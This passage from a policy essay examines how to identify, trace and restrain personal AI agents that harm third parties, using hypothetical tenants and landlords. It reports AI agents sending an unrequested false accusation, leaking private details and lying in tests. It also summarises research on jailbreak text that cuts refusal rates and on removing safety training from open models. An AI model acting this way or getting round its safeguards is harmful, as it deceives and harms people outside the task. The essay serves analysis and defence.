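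The method depends on a company to assign identifiers and keep the records. The authors have not worked out a solution for agents that people run themselves. They suggest a free, automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that secure connections to websites. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. A similar service for agents could help a site recognise Marek's agent again, but it would not reveal Marek's name.

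Identifiers could also incriminate the wrong person. Someone might steal Ana's identifier and use it to send spam, and she might lack the expertise to show that the system had failed. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

### Proof of what the user authorised

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that would record the user's permission. It builds on OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people log in to one service with an account from another. Ana would log in to an identity provider and register her agent there. She would then sign a delegation token, a small file that refers to two others, one about her and one about the agent. The token could limit what the agent may do, expire on a set date and include a way for services to check whether she had revoked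 it. A service could verify all three files before letting the agent act.

This could work for a locally run agent because the permission comes from Ana and not from the model's supplier. But the permission identifies her only as well as the identity provider does, and South and colleagues allow the provider to rely on an email account, which might be a throwaway.

If Ana's token allowed her agent to write to landlords and pay a deposit of up to €500, the accusation would have been within those limits, because it was a message to a landlord. South and colleagues prefer precise limits on what an agent can reach, such as particular accounts or folders, because ordinary software can enforce them. They acknowledge that such limits suit open-ended tasks less well. An instruction in plain language could forbid accusations, but they consider such instructions too unreliable to use alone. The token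 would therefore prove that Ana had authorised messages to landlords, but it would not settle whether she had authorised the accusation.

Established login systems record even less about an agent's authority. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that they were built for a person who is present to consent and who passes permission to a single program. If developers use them unchanged, an agent either acts with the user's login or gets a key that gives it far too much access. Ana's WhatsApp connection has a similar weakness because her agent acts as Ana.

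The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on the identity of software and AI agents in early 2026. According to *AI Identity*, an April review, the project identified the lack of a standard format for chains of delegation, in which one agent passes a task to another, as an obstacle to adoption by businesses. A business can issue identities to its staff and their agents, but a household has no department to do this.

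Tracing is further along for payments. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol with partners including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has agreed to buy. If the user is present, they sign the final basket and price. Otherwise the agent relies on a mandate they signed beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The seller and the payment company can later compare the purchase with the mandate.

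A mandate could settle a dispute about Ana's deposit, because the records would show if she had authorised €500 and her agent paid €900. Sellers and payment companies have reason to demand mandates, since they may otherwise lose the money in a dispute. But a private landlord who receives an ordinary bank transfer gets no mandate, and a payment record doesn't cover an accusation sent in a separate message.

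### A user who does not cooperate

Marek can avoid each of these systems without much skill.

| Method | What it can establish | How Marek can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical fingerprints | The type of agent visiting a website | Contact his target by email or chat |
| Signed requests | Control of a published key | Send unsigned requests, or change keys and addresses |
| Agent identifiers | Which agent acted and, through a company's records, its user | Run the agent without such a company |
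| Delegation tokens | Who gave permission, for what and until when | Give the agent his ordinary login |
| Purchase mandates | Which purchase the user agreed to | Pay by ordinary transfer |

If a property site refused every unsigned request, it would lock out most of its human visitors unless they could prove they were human, because people's browsers do not normally sign requests either. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated, human or evading anything. CAPTCHAs can no longer reliably show that a visitor is human, so the site would probably require an account with a verified name. People could then no longer look at flats anonymously, even though the rule was aimed at agents.

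*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a service that deals only with agents can demand an identifier from every visitor, but one that also serves people or ordinary programs may find this much harder. Chan and colleagues would still admit agents without identifiers, perhaps with a limit on how fast they can act. They think the case for requiring identification is strongest for large payments and for services for contacting people, where an agent can have the most effect.

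That approach could work for bulk messages. A messaging company could let an unidentified account write to five strangers a day and let an identified account write to 60. Ana would have a reason to identify her agent, but Marek would not, because he writes to only one person.

### The objection to naming every user

Requiring names would expose many people who have done nothing wrong. A tenant whose agent collects evidence against a threatening landlord may need to contact witnesses without revealing where she lives. Someone else may want an agent to ask clinics about an illness. If each agent used one permanent identifier, websites could combine its visits into a profile of its user, much as they do with cookies. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies might rank users and unfairly deny service to some, and that governments might force suppliers to reveal who uses particular agents.

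Detecting agents by their behaviour also reduces privacy, because a site must record how every visitor behaves. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 people, which found that a user loses 78 to 85 percent of their anonymity in the first 60 seconds of a new browsing session.

Complete anonymity can leave victims without a remedy. In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), someone placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy. Finnish law at the time did not let the police compel the internet provider to identify the person responsible. The European Court of Human Rights held that Finland had failed to protect the boy's private life.

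Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that limits abuse while protecting anonymity. An organisation called an anchor checks an agent's operator and issues a credential. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a site that it holds a valid credential from that anchor, without revealing anything else. The site doesn't learn who the operator is and can't link one visit to the next. It can still limit how many requests each agent makes, because an agent can use its credential to obtain an allowance from that site only once in a given period.

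This would help with the 200 flat-hunters' agents that swamp the same 60 landlords, because the problem there is the number of messages and nobody needs to know who sent them. It wouldn't help with the accusation, because a court could not learn from the credential who had used it. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that sites could not audit or block an individual bot, and warn that someone could collect several credentials if registration were cheap and easy. Their draft is at an early stage and has had no significant security analysis.

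### A pseudonym that a court can open

A pseudonymous credential would allow tracing in serious cases without giving every recipient Ana's name. An issuer would check her identity once and give her agent a credential with a random number. Landlords would see the number and the issuer. A landlord with a serious claim could ask a court to order the issuer to reveal her name. The issuer could give the agent a different number for each landlord, so that landlords could not use the numbers to link their records about her.

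The accused landlord would then need one order against one company, instead of having to pursue both the mail company and the internet provider before their records were deleted. The law could also set how long the issuer must keep the link, for instance until the victim's deadline to sue has passed.

The issuer could be a bank, a phone company, an identity provider or a public authority. Banks and many phone companies already know their customers' names, which would save users another identity check. A public authority might be more permanent, but many people would not want the state to hold a register of their agents. Hackers could steal the link from any of these issuers, an employee could sell it, or a government could demand it without a proper reason. To reduce these risks, legislators could split the link between two organisations, so that neither could identify Ana alone. That would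 not protect her from a court that granted orders too readily, or help a landlord if she had registered with stolen documents.

Courts already have tests for deciding when to identify someone. An English court can order a company that became innocently involved in a wrong to name the wrongdoer, a power the House of Lords confirmed in *Norwich Pharmacal* (1973). In a 2007 case about a football fans' forum, the judge ordered disclosure of the identities of those who had made serious allegations but protected those whose posts were merely abusive or trivial. A New Jersey appeals court set out a stricter procedure in *Dendrite v Doe* (2001). The claimant must try to notify the anonymous poster, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for the claim. The court then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously.

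Under either test, a landlord falsely accused of fraud would have a good case for learning the identity behind Ana's pseudonym, but a landlord who had only received an unwanted enquiry would not. The cost of applying would still deter people with small losses.

Vehicle registration is an example of a system with easier access to names. Anyone can note a number plate, but only the registration authority can link it to a name. In the United Kingdom, private parking companies obtain keepers' details from the authority more than ten million times a year, for a small fee and without a court order. The system is efficient, but it is not a narrow exception to drivers' privacy. A register of agents with the same rules might soon supply names to any business with a minor complaint.

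A number plate identifies the vehicle's keeper, who may not have been driving. When police are investigating certain offences, British law requires the keeper to tell them who was. Ana's flatmate might similarly have to say who was using an agent registered in his name, though only the log could show what instruction that person had given.

The comparison with license plates is weakest for people who refuse to register their agents. Police can see that a car has no plates and stop it, but an email from Marek's unregistered agent looks like an email from a person. To trace it, his former business partner would still have to start with the mail company.

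## Training agents to respect third parties

Developers can train a model to refuse some acts and to avoid others without being told to, and the model keeps this training even in a home where no company can monitor it. If agents reliably respected third parties, less would depend on the household exemption. For example, nobody would have to trace the accusation of fraud if Ana's agent had never written it, and a landlord would have little need for a right of access if no agent had compiled a file about them.

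### What respect could mean

The most modest aim is to train agents not to violate anyone's rights, for example by deceiving people, threatening them or breaking into their computers. That would have prevented the accusation, but not the 60 enquiries and probably not the file.

A second aim is for the agent to handle information about other people as the context allows, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity. In her theory, whether a transfer of information is acceptable depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. A tenant who reviews a landlord online wants other tenants to read the review, so Ana's agent may read it. But sending it to the landlord's employer could be a violation, even though the page is public. This aim covers cases that privacy law handles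 badly, because courts seldom protect publicly available information.

The most demanding aim is for agents to give some weight to other people's interests even when no right or confidence is at stake. Ana's agent might have written to the ten most suitable landlords first and waited until morning before troubling the other 50. Ana could have lost a flat as a result, so somebody has to decide how much weight is reasonable.

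### Bargaining for one side

Ana and the outgoing tenant want different prices for the furniture. An agent that always split the difference would be little use to her, and the tenant has an agent too. Human professionals combine loyalty to a client with limits on what they may do to the other side. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to third parties, but under the commentary, statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer may therefore say that a client won't go above €900 when she would pay €1,000.

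Anthropic sets a stricter standard for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct it wants from them. Claude should be helpful without being deceptive. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party but need not represent that party's interests. It could therefore keep Ana's limit secret but could not state a false one.

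An agent that gave the tenant's losses less weight than Ana's gains would still haggle over the price as hard as a selfish one. A €50 discount gains Ana €50 and costs the tenant €50. If the agent counts the tenant's loss at half its value, the discount is still a net gain of €25, and any other weight below one also leaves a net gain. The weight matters only when the tenant loses more than Ana gains, for example if stalling for a discount makes the tenant miss the removal van. Restraint over price therefore has to come from rules of conduct, such as a ban on inventing rival offers.

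### A choice in numbers

Suppose Ana's agent has reserved a second flat as a backup. Under option A, it cancels at the last moment, so Ana gains 100 and the second landlord loses 80. Under option B, it cancels after a day, so Ana gains 70 and the landlord loses 5. An agent that multiplies the landlord's loss by a weight *w* values A at 100 − 80*w* and B at 70 − 5*w*. The two are equal when 75*w* = 30, so the agent prefers B when *w* exceeds 0.4.

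| Rule | Choice | What the agent must know | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve only the user | A | Ana's gain | It accepts any loss to others, however large |
| Weight the third party's loss by *w* | B if *w* is above 0.4 | Both amounts, in comparable units | A wrong estimate changes the choice, and a large enough gain justifies any harm |
| Impose a loss of at most 10 | B | Whether the loss exceeds 10 | It ignores how much is at stake for the user, and many small losses can pass |

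The weighted rule is sensitive to errors. With a weight of 0.5, A is worth 60 and B 67.5, so the agent picks B. If it underestimates the landlord's loss under A as 60 instead of 80, A seems worth 70 and the agent picks A. It knows far more about Ana than about the landlord, so such errors will tend to favour her. Other people's agents will also have a reason to exaggerate their users' losses if they learn that Ana's agent counts them.

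A fixed limit requires less information but doesn't account for what the user gains. An agent with a limit of 10 would refuse to impose a loss of 11 on a landlord even if that saved Ana 5,000. It could also impose a loss of 80 in eight steps of 10, unless the limit applied to the whole task. For the 60 enquiries, the outcome depends on whether the limit applies to each landlord or to all of them together.

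Ordinary competition is a problem for both rules. When Ana gets a flat, the next applicant loses it, and that loss may be far greater than 10. Nobody thinks her agent should decline the flat for that reason. The designers have to leave out losses caused by fair competition, so they need to define which acts are unfair. A sensible agent would probably first rule out options that violate rights, then apply a limit or a weight only to those that remain.

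### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which would cover the landlords. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

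Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation for training agents to respect third parties. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. It wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Otherwise, the company argues, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

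How well a rule protects a third party depends on its level in this chain, because a user can explicitly override a user-level rule but nobody can override a root rule. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) made privacy a root rule. The model must not supply private information about people, even if it is available online. For example, if a user asks for the email addresses, home addresses and other details of everyone at a company, the model should decline to share the home addresses. For an exempt user, this is stricter than the GDPR, which lets Ana keep an address book. The model may share business contacts, so it could still list letting agents.

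The same version bans lying to third parties, but only at the user level, so a user can lift the ban by asking the agent to lie. Root rules would still forbid help with illegal acts. Ana had not asked her agent to lie, so it broke the rule. The rule against gratuitous abuse is also at the user level, so someone like Marek could lift it, and his target would lose that protection.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and finds the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. However, OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects, which matters to third parties, from the root level to the user level. Under the 2025 wording, the model was supposed to prefer the approaches least disruptive to users and non-users alike. A user can now explicitly set that rule aside, for instance by telling an agent to keep writing to landlords until one answers. Mowshowitz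 cites Anthropic's Claude Opus's assessment that the change makes no functional difference, given what users could already do.

The new version of the Model Spec also covers information from earlier conversations. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the spec adopts the term "contextual integrity" and gives the example of a user who has told the model that she is pregnant. The model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues. This example protects the user, but the same principle would keep an agent's notes on one landlord out of a message to another. In another example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with its user if the payee's bank details have changed.

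Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's new constitution* lists Claude's "principals", the parties it works for, as Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and end users. The landlords are not principals, but under the constitution, Claude should still be honest with everyone it deals with and not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf.

The chapter *Avoiding harm* compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. It holds acts that nobody requested to a higher standard than requested ones, and treats direct harm as worse than harm that occurs through another person's free choice. Nobody asked Ana's agent to send the accusation of fraud, and sending it caused harm directly, so the act was of the more serious kind by both measures.

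According to the chapter, Claude should also act in the most beneficial way when a user's wishes conflict with third parties' wellbeing. Taken literally, this means weighing everyone's interests equally, so Claude would choose option B. The contractor comparison suggests instead that the client decides within fixed limits. Anthropic doesn't quantify the weights or the limits. A model that followed OpenAI's approach might point out the landlord's loss, but it would probably choose A if Ana insisted and no root rule applied. OpenAI's approach makes the model's behaviour easier to predict, but Anthropic's is more likely to catch harms that no rule anticipated.

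### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would use the law to settle such conflicts. It argues that in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should design agents to comply with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The agent would be loyal to the person it serves but refuse to break the law for them. The law would impose duties directly on the agent.

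Extending the proposal to household agents would solve the problem of the guessed password, for which current law may hold nobody liable. A person who guessed it on purpose would be committing a crime, so a law-following agent would not guess it.

The proposal helps much less with the file. Morel and colleagues point out that the household exemption can apply when someone uses an AI privacy assistant for private purposes on their own devices. If the exemption also covers Ana, compiling the file breaks no data protection rule, and a law-following agent has no reason to refuse. The root level of OpenAI's new Spec has a similar gap where it relies on "applicable laws".

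A landlord might reply that the exemption protects only a "natural person", which an agent is not, so an agent with duties of its own might have to comply with the GDPR even though Ana does not. But O'Keefe and colleagues address acts that would be illegal if a human performed them, and Ana could probably keep much of this file lawfully. Lawmakers who wanted agents to have stricter duties than their users would have to write that into the law.

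The law could require suppliers to train agents as though the personal-use exemption did not exist. Ana's agent would then keep only what it needed, tell the landlords about its notes and correct mistakes in them, while Ana would have no duties. This would combine the lighter duties proposed for users with the option of regulating suppliers. The tenant who records her landlord's threats would need an exception here too.

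Obeying the law also helps little when the agent has its facts wrong. If the model produces a false accusation and treats it as true, the accusation can pass every legal check that assumes the facts are correct. A cruder rule would work better, such as having the agent refuse to make any damaging claim about a named person unless it can point to a source, and ask its user before sending a claim it can support.

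### Training for privacy and legal compliance

To train a model on legal compliance, developers need cases with known answers. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) used 6,348 real cases under the GDPR, the AI Act and the American health privacy law HIPAA. For each case, the model had to decide whether the law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or did not apply. They set aside a fifth of the cases for testing.

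OpenThinker-7B, a small open model, was trained in two stages. First, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its reasoning on the training cases, a verifier checked the answers, and OpenThinker-7B learned to imitate 5,080 of these examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, OpenThinker-7B worked through cases itself and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

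| Accuracy on test cases | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on which OpenThinker-7B is based | 88.05% | 76.74% | 47.16% | 70.65% |
| OpenThinker-7B before legal training | 87.26% | 81.39% | 70.50% | 79.71% |
| After imitation | 91.71% | 86.04% | 84.33% | 87.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.19% | 88.37% | 84.33% | 88.29% |

Imitation accounted for most of the gain from legal training. Reinforcement learning added less than one point to the average, or about four more correct verdicts in roughly 1,270 test cases. It helped more on a separate set of multiple-choice questions about details such as who had sent the information, where accuracy rose from 71.75 to 75.33 percent.

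The GDPR scores are less impressive than they look. The law prohibited the conduct in 2,462 of the 3,137 GDPR cases, so a model that always answered "prohibited" would be right about 78 percent of the time. The GDPR data also contain no cases labelled "not applicable", so the model had no examples of the household exemption to learn from. It might therefore treat Ana like a company, which would happen to protect the landlords.

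Models can also judge a case correctly and then act wrongly in it. *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) turned 493 privacy-sensitive situations into tasks for agents, such as writing a message with access to the user's emails and notes. When asked directly, models often recognised that they should not share a detail, then shared it while carrying out the task. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 percent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39 percent.

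Rewarding conduct instead of verdicts addresses this more directly. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on about 700 artificial tasks in which some details belonged in the answer and others did not. The training rewarded the model for including the first kind and penalized it for revealing the second. Leaks fell, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which the researchers had not used for training. An agent trained this way might be less likely to pass its notes on one landlord to the next. But the reward covers only what the agent discloses, so it would not discourage the agent from compiling the notes.

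### Tests of leaks, lies and harmful errands

An agent that rarely leaks details in a single task can still leak a substantial number over months of use. *CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tested models that stored personal details about a user and wrote messages to different recipients. As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 40, the share of details that GPT-5 had wrongly revealed at least once rose from 0.1 to 9.6 percent. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the share reached 25.1 percent. These details were about the user, but an agent that stores notes about landlords could reveal them in the same way. In 2026, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* also disclosed sensitive information to strangers who wrote to them.

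Models also deceive people when telling the truth conflicts with their task. In *AI-LieDar* (2024), Su, Zhou and colleagues gave models roles such as selling a product with a known defect to a simulated customer. Every model they tested was truthful in fewer than half of the conversations. Instructing the models to be truthful reduced the lying but did not end it. Bargaining over a used sofa creates this kind of conflict, though most household errands do not.

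Some models are more willing than others to carry out plainly harmful requests. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave agents 110 malicious tasks, with variations, in areas such as fraud and harassment. GPT-4o refused about 49 percent of them, and about 14 percent when the researchers added a standard text designed to get around its training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 85 percent without that text and about 17 percent with it.

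Developers have since replaced all of these models, and current ones may do much better, so the percentages don't estimate how an agent installed today would behave. Tests may also make models look worse than they are in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen found for OpenAI's. The more useful finding is the gap between what a model knows and what it does. Because of that gap, a supplier that wants to show its agent respects third parties has to let the agent carry out whole tasks and check what other people received.

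### What survives at home

Training protects third parties best when the user does not modify the model. Ana has not modified hers, so any training its developer gave it about false accusations still applies, and would also apply if she ran the model at home.

A user can weaken the training without technical skill by changing the agent's instructions. MJ Rathbun's instructions, for example, told it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Hosted services can add protection outside the model. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before the company's always-on agents act. OpenAI presents it mainly as a way to protect users and leave important decisions to them, but a similar check could look for harm to others. A user who runs an agent on a home computer can delete such a check.

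With an open-weight model, the user can remove the training. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Volkov removed the safety training from the smaller version of Llama 3 in one minute on a single graphics processor, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 30 minutes. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported a simpler method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In 13 open models, they identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals. When they suppressed it, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but kept most of their other abilities.

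Marek would not have to do this work himself, because anyone who can install a local agent can also download a model that someone else has modified. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) examined 8,608 online repositories of open models whose safety training had been modified. In a sample, the original models complied with 19.2 percent of unsafe requests on average, and the modified ones with 80 percent.

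Developers can make some abilities harder to restore by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. It failed about twice as many tasks as a result, but still scored far above its predecessor's 33 percent. General programming skill probably makes up for much of the missing material.

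Filtering can work better for specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about that subject. They could still use the information if it was supplied in the prompt, and an agent with web search can find and supply it itself.

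Neither result is likely to help the landlords much. A developer can try to withhold the knowledge needed to break into a computer or make a pathogen, but writing a false accusation, pestering someone or noting down an address takes only ordinary language. A model that lacked those abilities could not write Ana's enquiries either. Developers can make a model less inclined to cause harms of this kind, but a determined user can change that.

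### Whether users would keep a considerate agent

Users have a reason to prefer agents that disregard third parties. An agent that chooses option B leaves Ana 30 worse off than one that chooses A, and a competitor could advertise the difference. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) found a similar conflict. Survey participants approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers.

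Suppose each person is the user once and the third party once, with the same numbers as in the earlier choice. Each person ends up with 70 − 5 = 65 if all agents choose B, but only 100 − 80 = 20 if all choose A. Yet whatever the others do, a person gains 30 by switching from B to A. Users who each follow their own interest therefore all end up worse off, which is an argument for a common standard that suppliers adopt together or the law imposes.

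People also cheat more readily when they can leave the details to a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were when they set a goal for a machine on a scale from accuracy to profit. These participants could profit from false reports without telling the machine to lie, and a user who asks an agent to get the lowest possible price is in much the same position.

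However, most people never change their software's settings. The usability researcher Jared Spool collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users and reported in 2011 that fewer than 5 percent had changed anything. The survey was informal, and those users had little to gain from changing Word. An agent's user may also have little to gain, since telling an agent to bargain hard in Project Deal made no significant difference to the result. Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheated less when they had to give the machine explicit rules than when they could choose a vague goal, which suggests that design matters. Explicitly forbidding the machine to cheat on the task worked better than general appeals to ethics.

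The thousands of modified models show that some demand exists, but not how many people use them for personal agents. Some people download them to write violent fiction or test security, and intend no harm. If 5 percent of 100,000 users removed their agent's restraints, the other 95,000 agents would still have them, and accidents like Ana's would become rarer. But the 5,000 users who removed them would probably include most of those who want to harm someone.
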